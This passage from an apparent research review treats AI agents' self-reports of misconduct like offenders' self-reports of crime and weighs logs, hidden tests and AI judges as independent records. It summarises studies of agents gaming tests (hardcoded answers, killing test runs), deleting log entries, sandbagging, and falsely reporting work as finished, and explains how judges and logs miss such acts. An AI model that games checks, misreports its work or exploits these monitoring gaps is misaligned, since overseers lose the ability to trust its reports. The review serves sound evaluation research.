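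Those who do take part may have strong reasons to conceal what they did. *Measuring Outcomes in Evaluations of Interventions to Prevent Youth Crime and Violence* (Humayun, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot trial with young people at risk of exploitation by criminal groups, which often threaten them. 80% of participants claimed to have done nothing worse than skip school or dodge fares, although their case records suggested otherwise. The paper also reports that staff in several trials objected to the questions because asking them might stigmatize participants and damage their trust. It recommends that most evaluations of prevention programs measure known causes of offending instead, and track crime itself later through official data.

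Offenders may report their crimes more fully when they trust the interviewer. Zufelt, Shapley and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Self-Reports of Criminal and Illicit Activity*, found that 144 recently incarcerated people in Illinois reported slightly more crime than state records showed. They attribute this to the trust their interviewers had built, but could not test that explanation because they had no comparison group.

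### Good enough for research

Thornberry and Krohn conclude that self-reports of crime are acceptably accurate for most research purposes. They find moderate to strong agreement with outside records, but concede that people leave out a considerable amount, especially when the offenses are serious. Huizinga and Elliott are more guarded. They point out that most researchers who had judged the method valid, themselves included, had a stake in that conclusion, since a negative one would have cast doubt on years of their own work. They also reject the common defense that self-reports of crime do as well as other measures in social science. Many of those measures cover loosely defined attitudes, but offenses are acts that can be counted, so self-reports of them should meet a higher standard.

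Researchers can tolerate a good deal of error because they mostly study groups. To find out whether boys with delinquent friends commit more offenses, they only need averages that are roughly right, and one boy's exaggeration can offset another's omission. Judging an individual takes much more precision. Huizinga and Elliott cite a 1927 calculation that a reliability of 0.50 is enough to locate a group's average, but 0.94 is needed to place one person equally well. The National Youth Survey's reliability for the number of offenses was 0.75, well below the level needed for individuals.

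The answers about robbery in New York show that a single denial can be weak evidence. The respondents were in custody and had more reason than most survey respondents to be careful. About 27% of them had a robbery arrest on file. The share was 67% among those who admitted to one, so an admission was informative, but the share was still 24% among the roughly 820 who denied it.

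## What can serve as an independent record of a model's behavior

Researchers who checked offenders' answers against official files depended on the quality of those files. Weis, in *Issues in the Measurement of Criminal Careers*, calls the files the standard outside criterion for other measures of crime, although they cover only a selective sample of crimes and criminals. Geerken (1994), in *Rap Sheets in Criminological Research*, used the records of burglars and armed robbers in New Orleans to study how errors get into rap sheets, the official lists of a person's arrests.

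Most of the errors were omissions. State and FBI systems relied on fingerprint cards from the local police, who failed to report about 18% of arrests, and the FBI rejected 11% of the cards it received. Geerken estimates that these two problems alone kept 27% of arrests out of such systems. When Widom searched local, state and FBI files for the same people, only 28.4% of the arrests she found were in all three, and 43.6% were in just one. False entries are rarer, partly because people can sue over an arrest that is not theirs, while omitting one has no legal consequences.

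The missing arrests also distorted comparisons between Black and white offenders. In the New Orleans files alone, Black offenders averaged 3.04 earlier arrests for serious crimes and white offenders averaged 1.62. Including arrests from other places narrowed the gap, to 3.73 and 3.52, because far more of the white offenders had come from outside Louisiana. A researcher with only the local file would have mistaken many truthful answers by white offenders for exaggeration.

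Records of AI models have faults similar to those in arrest records, which can be misleading even about the arrests they include. About 37% of arrests with several serious charges covered crimes from separate occasions, which state and FBI files list under a single date. And when a prison submits a new inmate's fingerprints to confirm his identity, the file may wrongly show a second arrest.

### Two conditions for independence

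A record is independent of a self-report if it comes from another source and its errors do not share a cause with the errors in the self-report. The first condition rules out an agent's own progress notes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares an agent's plan, its final report and the log of its tool calls. The agent wrote the plan and the report, so only the log can serve as an independent record.

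The second condition is easier to overlook. Suppose a testing program crashes but returns the message "all tests passed". The agent passes this message on to the user, and the log stores it too. Both contain the same error, even though the log does not come from the agent's report. Shared errors make self-reports look more accurate than they are.

A second model that judges the run from its transcript can repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly states in its reasoning that a step succeeded, it may repeat the claim in its report, and the judge may accept it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that model judges pass more failed runs when the agent's reasoning is misleading, even when the agent's actions are unchanged.

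### Verifiers and hidden tests

Programs that check a result come closest to meeting both conditions. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, gave models four numbers and asked for an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. A program can evaluate the expression, so there is no doubt about whether the model failed. But as Feng and colleagues point out, this does not show whether a model that failed without saying so had noticed its error.

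An exact record also doesn't fix errors in scoring the self-reports. In eight training runs of a larger model, the automatic detector that Feng and colleagues used estimated that the model admitted 6 to 63% of its failures, depending on the run. After a correction based on blind reading of the answers, the estimates were 17 to 100%.

Detecting cheating requires more evidence than a test of the result. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on tests that a program could pass by trickery, for instance by ending the test process before any test could fail. A stricter evaluator, not used in training, called each program directly and compared its output with the right answer. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it passed the training tests, failed the stricter evaluator's tests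 and contained one of three known tricks. They inspected 400 programs that met these criteria, and all were hacks.

That inspection did not cover programs that the definition had cleared. Some agents cheated by writing the expected answers for the test cases into their programs. Such a program could pass the strict evaluator, which used the same test cases, and this trick was not one of the three. If an agent truthfully confessed to it, the record would make the confession look false.

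Hidden tests are also often faulty. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 programming problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and 35.5% had tests so narrow that they rejected many working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a single hidden test suite. Of these, 24 made the suite reject correct work and 2 made it accept incorrect work. *Veritas* (2026) found both kinds of error in the official checkers of six benchmarks. In one benchmark, the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

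If a faulty test rejects a working program, an agent that truthfully says the program works will seem to have made a false claim. *AgentSWE* (2026), which checked the reports of agents that build other agents, avoids this problem. It counts a report as unsupported only if the records of the run contradict it, so failing a hidden test is not enough.

### Tool and file logs

Logs can settle claims about an agent's conduct that a test of the finished program cannot. In one *AgentSWE* run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both of its trial cases. The log showed that the final file differed from every version the agent had run, so the agent had not seen the final program work, though it might have worked. In this part of the study, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted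 partial completion or failure.

The best logs are ones the agent cannot alter. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) placed agents in projects with a planted file that Python would load in place of a real library. One agent noticed the file and told the user that the file had never run, but an independent log showed 19 executions. Checking the project folder afterwards would not have been enough, because some agents deleted or overwrote the marker the planted file left behind.

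A log shows which commands ran, but not always what they established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for errors in code. The agent cut the output to one line, which showed how many files the linter had checked and that it had made no fixes, and then told the user that everything was clean. That line shows only that the linter finished. Claims about whether something happened at all are easier to score. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts runs in which an agent claims that the tests pass without having run any, or runs a destructive command and never mentions it.

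Logs have gaps as well. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a tool that runs many operations in one script. The agent took 86% of its 1,283 actions through this tool, but the logs listed each script as a single call. Logs also lose entries when a component fails. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes without being told to, when this raised their reward.

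### Judgments by other models and by people

Tests and logs can't settle whether an agent misled a colleague or broke the spirit of an instruction. Researchers usually leave such questions to a judge, a second model that reads the run and labels it. They check the judge by having people label some of the same cases.

Four studies from 2026 did this for different tasks. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* tested judges that decide whether an answer is a hack or whether a text openly describes one. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, the judge decided whether a model had exploited the loophole that a later rule change closed. Hu and colleagues had three models judge whether an agent's written reasoning disclosed its hack. *BAITBENCH* deliberately chose difficult runs, especially ones on which its two judges had disagreed.

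| What the judge decided | Comparisons with people | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is a hack, or a text describes one | 240 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Whether a model exploited a particular loophole | 100 | 93% | 0.86 |
| Whether reasoning disclosed a hack (three judges) | 150 each | 87–93% | 0.70–0.83 |
| Whether a difficult run was a hack (two judges) | 25 each | 76% | not reported |

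Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each side kept its label proportions but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when violations are rare. Suppose a judge and a person each flag 10 of 1,000 runs, and no run gets a flag from both. They agree on 98% of the runs, but kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a kappa of −0.01 for one judge on tampering with the system environment, a rare violation, and 0.85 for the same judge on file reads. The paper attributes the low value mostly to rarity, which does make kappa very sensitive to a few disagreements. But a record of violations has to identify the right runs, and a kappa near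 zero gives no evidence that the judge can do that.

False alarms are just as damaging. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges on 5,021 labeled cases. The best were right more than 93% of the time, and individual judges wrongly flagged from 2.2% to 35.3% of clean cases. In the earlier example of an agent with 100 violations in 1,000 runs, a judge with the lowest of these rates would wrongly flag about 20 of the 900 clean runs. Even if the judge caught every real violation, the agent's truthful denials in those 20 runs would be counted as omissions, raising its apparent omission rate from 20% to about 33%.

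Judges that are accurate on short cases may not be as accurate on agents. Four of the six judges did 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points worse on the two datasets of long runs with tools than on the others. Judges can also disagree when the question is vague. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three judges rated how susceptible agents were to manipulation, and kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.13 to 0.30. Some runs may also go unscored. *Incident-Arena* (2026) had scores for only 2,272 of 3,000 runs because model providers refused the rest. If the refused transcripts are the most alarming, the worst violations will be missing from the record.

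Adding a second judge gives limited protection against error because judges tend to make the same mistakes. The three judges that Hu and colleagues used agreed with one another on 93 to 97% of cases, more often than most of them agreed with the human annotator. All three found concealment in 30 to 35% of cases, while the annotator found it in 24%. In *BAITBENCH*, the two judges agreed on 93.6% of all runs, but when they agreed on a difficult run, a person gave the same label only 78% of the time.

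Human reviewers also make mistakes. The two annotators in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* agreed on 93% of labels overall, but their kappa fell to 0.33 and 0.44 when they read models' reasoning on two of the tasks. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, two annotators agreed on 83% of cases and a third person settled the rest. Human labels are also expensive, so most of these validation samples are small. A reviewer who starts with the agent's own account of the run can be misled by it, just as a model can.

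The material a judge reads therefore matters as much as the choice of judge. *Trilemma* (2026) uses two stages of judging. The first judge sees the agent's messages and tool results but not its reasoning, and may call a claim false only if it contradicts something the agent had already read. The second judge sees the reasoning up to the flagged message and must quote a passage in which the agent acknowledged the problem. The first judge, like any scorer of the record, should also not see the confession or the final report.

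### Behaviors planted by training

Researchers can also create a model organism, a model that they train to have a known bad behavior. They then know what the model would admit if it were honest. But training only gives the model a tendency, so they still need to record whether it acted on that tendency in a particular run.

Researchers also can't assume that the model knows about its behavior. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex.

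Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For three families, the developers had checked only how the models behaved. One team wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (sandbagging means underperforming on purpose). The best evidence came from models that secretly assume the user is a man, or a woman, and deny it when asked. But one of the models trained to assume the user is a woman assumed a man 23% of the time.

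Cooney and colleagues then built 13 organisms of their own from two versions of the Qwen model, covering seven hidden behaviors. For each behavior, they wrote instructions that described it and told the model how to answer direct questions about it. Another model generated about 2,000 questions, Qwen answered them under these instructions, and a third model lightly edited the answers. The researchers then trained Qwen on the edited answers without the instructions. To check that a model held the hidden belief, they relied mainly on its written reasoning and discarded runs in which that reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

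After training, the model organisms discuss the secret in their reasoning but deny knowing it in their replies. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one of them reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine forms. When a user asked what gender it thought they were, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and did.

Because the training material included the reasoning, these models might have learned to write about a belief that does not affect their behavior. Cooney and colleagues therefore wrote new questions on which the belief mattered only indirectly, such as a mathematics problem disguised as a job interview puzzle. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one, and the organisms that underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so in 94% of cases. A model can answer some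 of these questions properly without using the belief, so even a perfect organism would not reach 100%. The paper reports this test for only six of the 13 organisms, so the evidence of belief for the other seven is mainly their reasoning.

The method is circular, by the paper's own account. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already be able to detect the lie in some setting. Their collection therefore contains only detectable lies, in this case ones visible in the model's reasoning. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while three other detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had also used the reasoning to verify the model's beliefs.

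Tests of self-reports also have this problem. If a model organism does not hold the hidden belief, its denial is still false and counts towards the omission rate, but is not evidence of concealment. The collection would also exclude any model that kept its secret out of both its reasoning and its replies.

### What an incomplete record does to the results

Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in 1,000 runs, at most one per run. The record contains 60 of them. The agent confesses to 70 of the 100, never confesses falsely, and is equally likely to confess to a violation whether or not it is on record.

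| | Agent confesses | Agent does not confess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation on record | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Violation not on record | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A reverse record check still gives the correct omission rate of 30%, since the agent omits 18 of the 60 recorded violations. A forward record check makes 40% of the confessions look false although all are true, because it finds no record of 28 of the 70. Comparing report and record for all 1,000 runs is also misleading, because the agent seems to report 10 violations too many when it actually reports 30 too few.

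The omission rate is correct only because the record contains a fair sample of the violations. The sample is unlikely to be fair if conspicuous violations are easier to record and also harder to deny. Suppose 50 of the 100 violations are conspicuous, such as deleting a test file, and 50 are subtle, such as adding a special case to a long program. The record contains all the conspicuous violations and 10 of the subtle ones, again 60 in total. The agent confesses to 45 conspicuous and 25 subtle violations, again 70 in total.

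Of the 60 recorded violations, the agent now reports 45 conspicuous ones and about 5 of the 10 subtle ones. The omission rate appears to be 10/60, or 17%, although the true rate is still 30%. The estimate is too low because the agent omits half of its subtle violations and few subtle violations are on record. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the rate for each type separately, here 10% for conspicuous violations and 50% for subtle ones. They cannot combine the two rates correctly unless they know the total number of subtle violations.

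The bias can also go the other way. An agent might assume that the user can already see everything in the log and mention only what is missing from it. A reverse check would then make the agent look more secretive than it is.

### Estimating the dark figure from two lists

Under certain assumptions, the overlap between the record and the confessions lets us estimate how many violations are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals in a first catch, release them, and see how many in a second catch carry a mark. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a version for two inspectors who look for defects in the same products. This version needs only the number of defects that each inspector found alone and the number that both found.

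Suppose the record contains 100 violations and the agent confesses to 90, of which 60 are also on record. The agent has then confessed to 60% of the recorded violations. If it confessed to the same share of all its violations, the total is 90/0.6, or 150. In general, the estimate is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of entries they share. The dark figure, the number of violations missing from the record, is then 50. The agent confessed to 30 of these, and the other 20 are on neither list. The Chapman estimate, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, is a common correction for small numbers and gives a total of 149.7.

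The method assumes that being on one list does not make a violation more likely to be on the other. With the conspicuous and subtle violations above, the lists have 60 and 70 entries and share 50, so the estimate is 84 instead of 100. The method also requires researchers to match entries between the lists correctly. If a researcher overlooks 10 of the 60 matches in the new example, the estimate rises from 150 to 180.

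False confessions inflate the estimate too. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) mentions a similar problem in ecology, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If 10 of the 90 confessions were false, the correct estimate would be 100 × 80/60, or about 133. The two-list method treats all 30 unmatched confessions as true, while a forward record check treats them all as false. The two lists alone cannot show how many of the 30 are false, so a researcher would have to measure false confessions separately, for instance in runs where the agent had no opportunity to break the rule.

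Theodoro tested the method on agents' actions, but not on confessions. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions and interrupted the systems that collected two of the logs, so that on average 6.8% of a run's actions were in no log. A separate list came from the final state of the files and data that the agents had changed. Combining the logs with this list gave a 95% confidence interval that contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing problems. With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the interruption had removed the same actions from both.

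A researcher can't tell from the results when an assumption has failed. Theodoro simulated logs that lost 20% more of the actions that the final state did not show. The share of intervals that contained the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals were hardly any wider.

Confessions have one advantage as a second list, since a model can still confess when the log has crashed. But a model may have information about what the log contains. If it confesses only to recorded violations, every confession has a match, *m* equals *n*₂, and the estimate equals the number of recorded violations. The estimated dark figure is then zero, however many unrecorded violations the model leaves out.

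## How well models' accounts of themselves match their behavior

A model can describe its own conduct accurately even without special training to confess. Its accuracy depends largely on whether it is predicting its behavior or describing work it has just finished. Predictions are harder to get right, but accurate ones would be very useful to a company choosing a model, because they would reveal misbehavior before it happens.

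### Predicting rates of behavior

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, is one of the largest tests of such predictions. Its nine evaluations cover demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to a user's pushback, gaming a scoring rule, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing a customer over to a human, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The study covers nine different models but lists twelve, because three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) appear both with and without reasoning.

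Each evaluation covers many conditions, which in the pushback evaluation are academic subjects. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each subject, the user insists that another option is right, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. Separately, they ask the model to predict this rate for each subject. The correlation between predicted and measured rates measures how well the model predicts which subjects it will abandon correct answers in most often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would not abandon a correct answer in any subject, and a constant prediction like this is scored as a correlation of zero.

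Measured rates contain random error, so even a perfect predictor would not correlate perfectly with them. If a model gives way on 30% of questions in the long run, its rate in a sample of 20 will typically be off by about ten percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar calculated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. They simulated pairs of repeated measurements, calculated how well each pair agreed (the reliability), and took the square root. A reliability of 0.64, for example, gives a ceiling of 0.8. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5, as well as those in which the model behaved the same way in every condition, since these had no pattern to predict. Several frontier models, for example, never committed the harmful act in some evaluations.

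Blandfort and Pawar chose the best version of each question on one part of the data and tested it on the rest. The average correlations were:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, shown its own results in other conditions | +0.19 |
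| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same results | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, shown the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, shown the exact items (average) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior (average) | +0.53 |

Direct questions were nearly useless. Showing the models the exact items helped, but the typical result was still only 27% of the noise ceiling.

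### Knowing oneself or knowing AI models

The questions about AI agents in general are a control, because a model's prediction can match the record without using any information specific to that model. If all AI models changed their answers under pushback more often on law than on arithmetic, a model that had learned this from texts about AI could predict its own pattern fairly well.

Models' predictions did not become worse when the question was about AI agents in general, as they should have if the models had used knowledge of themselves. The correlation with behavior was 0.03 higher (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.03 to 0.10). Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behavior better still, although that figure averages several models' answers, which cancels some of their random errors. In a more direct comparison, each model's predictions correlated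 with its own behavior at +0.27 and with other models' behavior at +0.25.

A model can show self-knowledge only where its behavior differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this difference as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the others, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the other models account for 56% of the reliable variation, and 44% is specific to the model. The model-specific share was about 4% for factual knowledge, since models tend to find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules.

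A failure to predict factual knowledge is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. The airline evaluation should be a better test, but its correlation was only +0.01 when models predicted from a description and +0.11 when they saw the exact items. However, it had just seven test conditions, and the models saw only the opening of each long conversation. I put more weight on the pattern across all nine evaluations than on this result.

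Models' predictions based on exact items seemed to contain some information that other models' behavior could not supply. They still correlated with behavior at +0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20) after the researchers removed everything that the other models' average rates predicted. This could reflect some self-knowledge, or the models may have picked up on details of the items that an average doesn't capture. Frontier models' direct self-reports were not clearly better than those of smaller models, though the interval was too wide to rule out a modest improvement. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself instead of AI agents in general was more flattering answers.

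A company can thus use a model's predictions to learn something about which situations tend to cause trouble for AI models. The predictions are much less useful for choosing between two models, because they mostly describe behavior the models share.

### Questionnaires about habits and intentions

Other researchers have given models questionnaires like those psychologists use for people. Most of these ask about human personality traits, so a poor match with behavior might mean only that the traits don't suit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 new items about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

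The answers were internally consistent, with a reliability of at least 0.93 on every scale. To compare them with behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated all of the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but its confidence interval included zero, and models that called themselves wordy did not reliably write longer replies.

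Human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, but their correlation with the models' self-descriptions was −0.14, so unclear ratings can't explain the mismatch. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

The same study gives a reason for caution in using AI judges' ratings as the behavioral record. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The self-reports and the judges' ratings may reflect the same idea of how a good assistant behaves, in which case their errors are not independent. The difference between the two correlations was just significant in a single test (*p* = 0.04), so it needs replication.

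Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap in advice from 25 models. They rewrote questionnaire statements as general recommendations, then wrote scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions, one of which follows the recommendation. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. *AgentHabit* reports better results for everyday tasks, where models' descriptions of their typical behavior matched the most common recorded behavior on about half of 23 aspects.

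### When stated intentions do match behavior

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found much closer agreement under some conditions. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward each task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. The other tasks tested whether a model goes along with others' opinions (sycophancy), states its confidence honestly, and links social groups with stereotypes (implicit bias). Each model did every task in 54 settings, which varied the temperature (a control on randomness), random seed, instructions and questionnaire version.

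In half of the experiment, the model answered the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation. In the other half, it did the task in a new conversation, where it could not see its answers. The table gives the correlations between self-report and behavior:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
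| Risk in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation between self-reports and behavior in the same conversation was +0.40, within the range psychologists find between people's intentions and actions. Standard personality questions predicted almost nothing even within the same conversation, so asking about the specific behavior helped.

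For sycophancy, however, the agreement depended on the questionnaire being in view. The models' answers were fairly consistent between the two halves of the experiment (0.59), but their behavior was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire influenced what the models did next. A model that has just answered that it will resist pressure may resist because of that answer. Such an answer can be useful for influencing a model, but it does not show how the model would have behaved if it had not been asked.

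For implicit bias, the paper describes the link between self-report and behavior as surviving in separate conversations. That is true of the link's strength, but the correlation is negative. A model produced more stereotyped responses in settings where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, so anyone who took its statements at face value would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

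Honesty about confidence is the best remaining evidence that self-reports can predict behavior in a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues treat it as provisional, partly because the honesty task's design ruled out one of their checks. The two conversations also had the same temperature, seed and instructions, which could have affected both the self-reports and the behavior. When the researchers pooled all tasks, only 2 of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations.

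These findings are compatible with the near-zero results elsewhere. *Strangers to Themselves* measured predictions and behavior separately, so the right-hand column is the fairer comparison. The studies also test different abilities. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a model's answers and behavior change together when its settings change. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can identify the situations in which it misbehaves most, and Contreras tested whether it can place itself among other models. When its instructions change, a model might well become both more cautious and more likely to describe itself as cautious, yet be unable to tell whether it is more cautious than other models.

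### Asking about an answer the model has just given

A model asked about something it has already done doesn't have to predict its behavior. METR asked o3 questions like this in 2025, but only about cases where it had cheated, and not about honest work.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, for example about the Tiananmen Square protests. Nobody had trained these models for an experiment on lying, so they are more natural test cases than model organisms. The main tests used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

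To build the record of facts, the researchers wrote 90 questions on sensitive topics and had GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored in this way, answer each one 20 times. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by another model. A Qwen answer counted as truthful if it mentioned over half of the relevant facts, contradicted none and scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty. It counted as untruthful if it mentioned no more than half and scored 50 or less. The researchers excluded answers that met neither definition.

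The models could evidently produce many of the facts they withheld. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before it was trained on examples of honesty unrelated to the sensitive topics, and 73% afterward.

After each answer, the researchers asked the model: "Did you make any factually inaccurate or biased statements in your last response?" Qwen3-32B's replies helped separate untruthful answers from truthful ones, although it also confessed after some truthful answers. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A reverse record check would have covered only the untruthful answers, so it would have missed the smaller model's false confessions and counted all its other confessions as accurate.

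Both models did better when the researchers attributed the same answers to another model and asked whether the answers were accurate. They then performed almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini on the same task. This suggests that the models could recognize untruthful answers and that something about the follow-up question lowered their performance.

The models were not necessarily protecting themselves, because the two questions differed in more than whose answer they were about. The question about another model's work also asked whether the answer was evasive, while the follow-up about a model's own answer asked only about inaccurate or biased statements. An answer could count as untruthful for leaving out most of the facts, even if it stated nothing false. A model that replied "no" after such an answer might have taken the question literally. A better comparison would use identical wording and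 change only the supposed author.

### Final reports against the logs

Coding agents normally end their work with a summary for the user, so they produce many self-reports without being asked about misbehavior. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared 435 such reports from real sessions with the logs of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Of those 162 reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The study also labeled 2,356 individual claims, and the accuracy figures it gives for its automatic detector imply that roughly a fifth were false or unsupported.

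Agents seem to report what they did more accurately than what it achieved. In a separate set of 339 faulty claims, 69% overstated the success of the work, while only 4% misstated whether or when an action happened or what it changed. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

These 339 claims all come from conversations in which a user challenged the agent and the agent conceded. Because the sample excludes cases where the agent didn't concede, it can't be used to measure how often agents admit a false claim when challenged. It may also overrepresent errors that users soon notice, such as a fix that doesn't work, compared with those they may never learn about, such as a skipped check.

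In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also relied on users' complaints. They found 16,118 breakdowns between developer and agent in 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.6% of these breakdowns. Its share of breakdowns grew over time, although breakdowns as a whole became less common. These figures omit false reports that developers believed, because developers didn't complain about them.

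Even accurate reports leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that final reports in real coding sessions mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Most of the missing actions were presumably routine, so this figure doesn't measure how often reports omit violations. Still, a user can't assume that an action missing from the report never happened.

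The paper also compared agents' reports with the plans they had stated beforehand. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55. An agent that planned to edit a file and run the tests, for instance, might skip the tests but still report doing both.

Part of this pattern comes from how the paper measures resemblance. It reduces the plan, log and report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and finds the longest sequence that any two share. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. The report then shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so it can't resemble the plan more than it resembles the log. The correlation therefore overstates the evidence that agents change their accounts of their work to fit the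 plan.

The paper's figure for unsupported claims, 35%, does not confirm the 37% above, because it is a share of claims rather than of reports. It also comes from an AI judge that agreed with a human reader on only 56% of 99 claims. When they disagreed, the judge had usually accepted a claim that the reader rejected. One claim the reader rejected was "All tests pass", from a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them. The paper draws no conclusion from the 35% figure. Both studies used the same collection of sessions, SWE-chat, which also supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data. Most of its sessions come from one product, Claude Code, so the results may not hold for other agents.

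In one part of *AgentSWE*, which used controlled tasks, coding agents modified other agents, and the researchers checked what the modified agents said about their own work. In 13 of the 33 runs that produced a working delivery, at least one statement contradicted the logs or the resulting files. In another part, DeepSeek V4 Flash reported that two test scores had stayed at zero in every round, although its own notes showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tests on which its final version had become worse.

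### Why finished work is easier to describe

Models' reports on finished work have been more accurate than their predictions of their own behavior, although researchers measure the two too differently for an exact comparison. Models' direct predictions gave almost no information about where they would misbehave, while researchers found no false or unsupported claims in nearly two thirds of the final reports from real coding sessions. Kimi K3's final reports were also more accurate than its predictions, but the pattern does not hold for every model, since Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained its cheating clearly.

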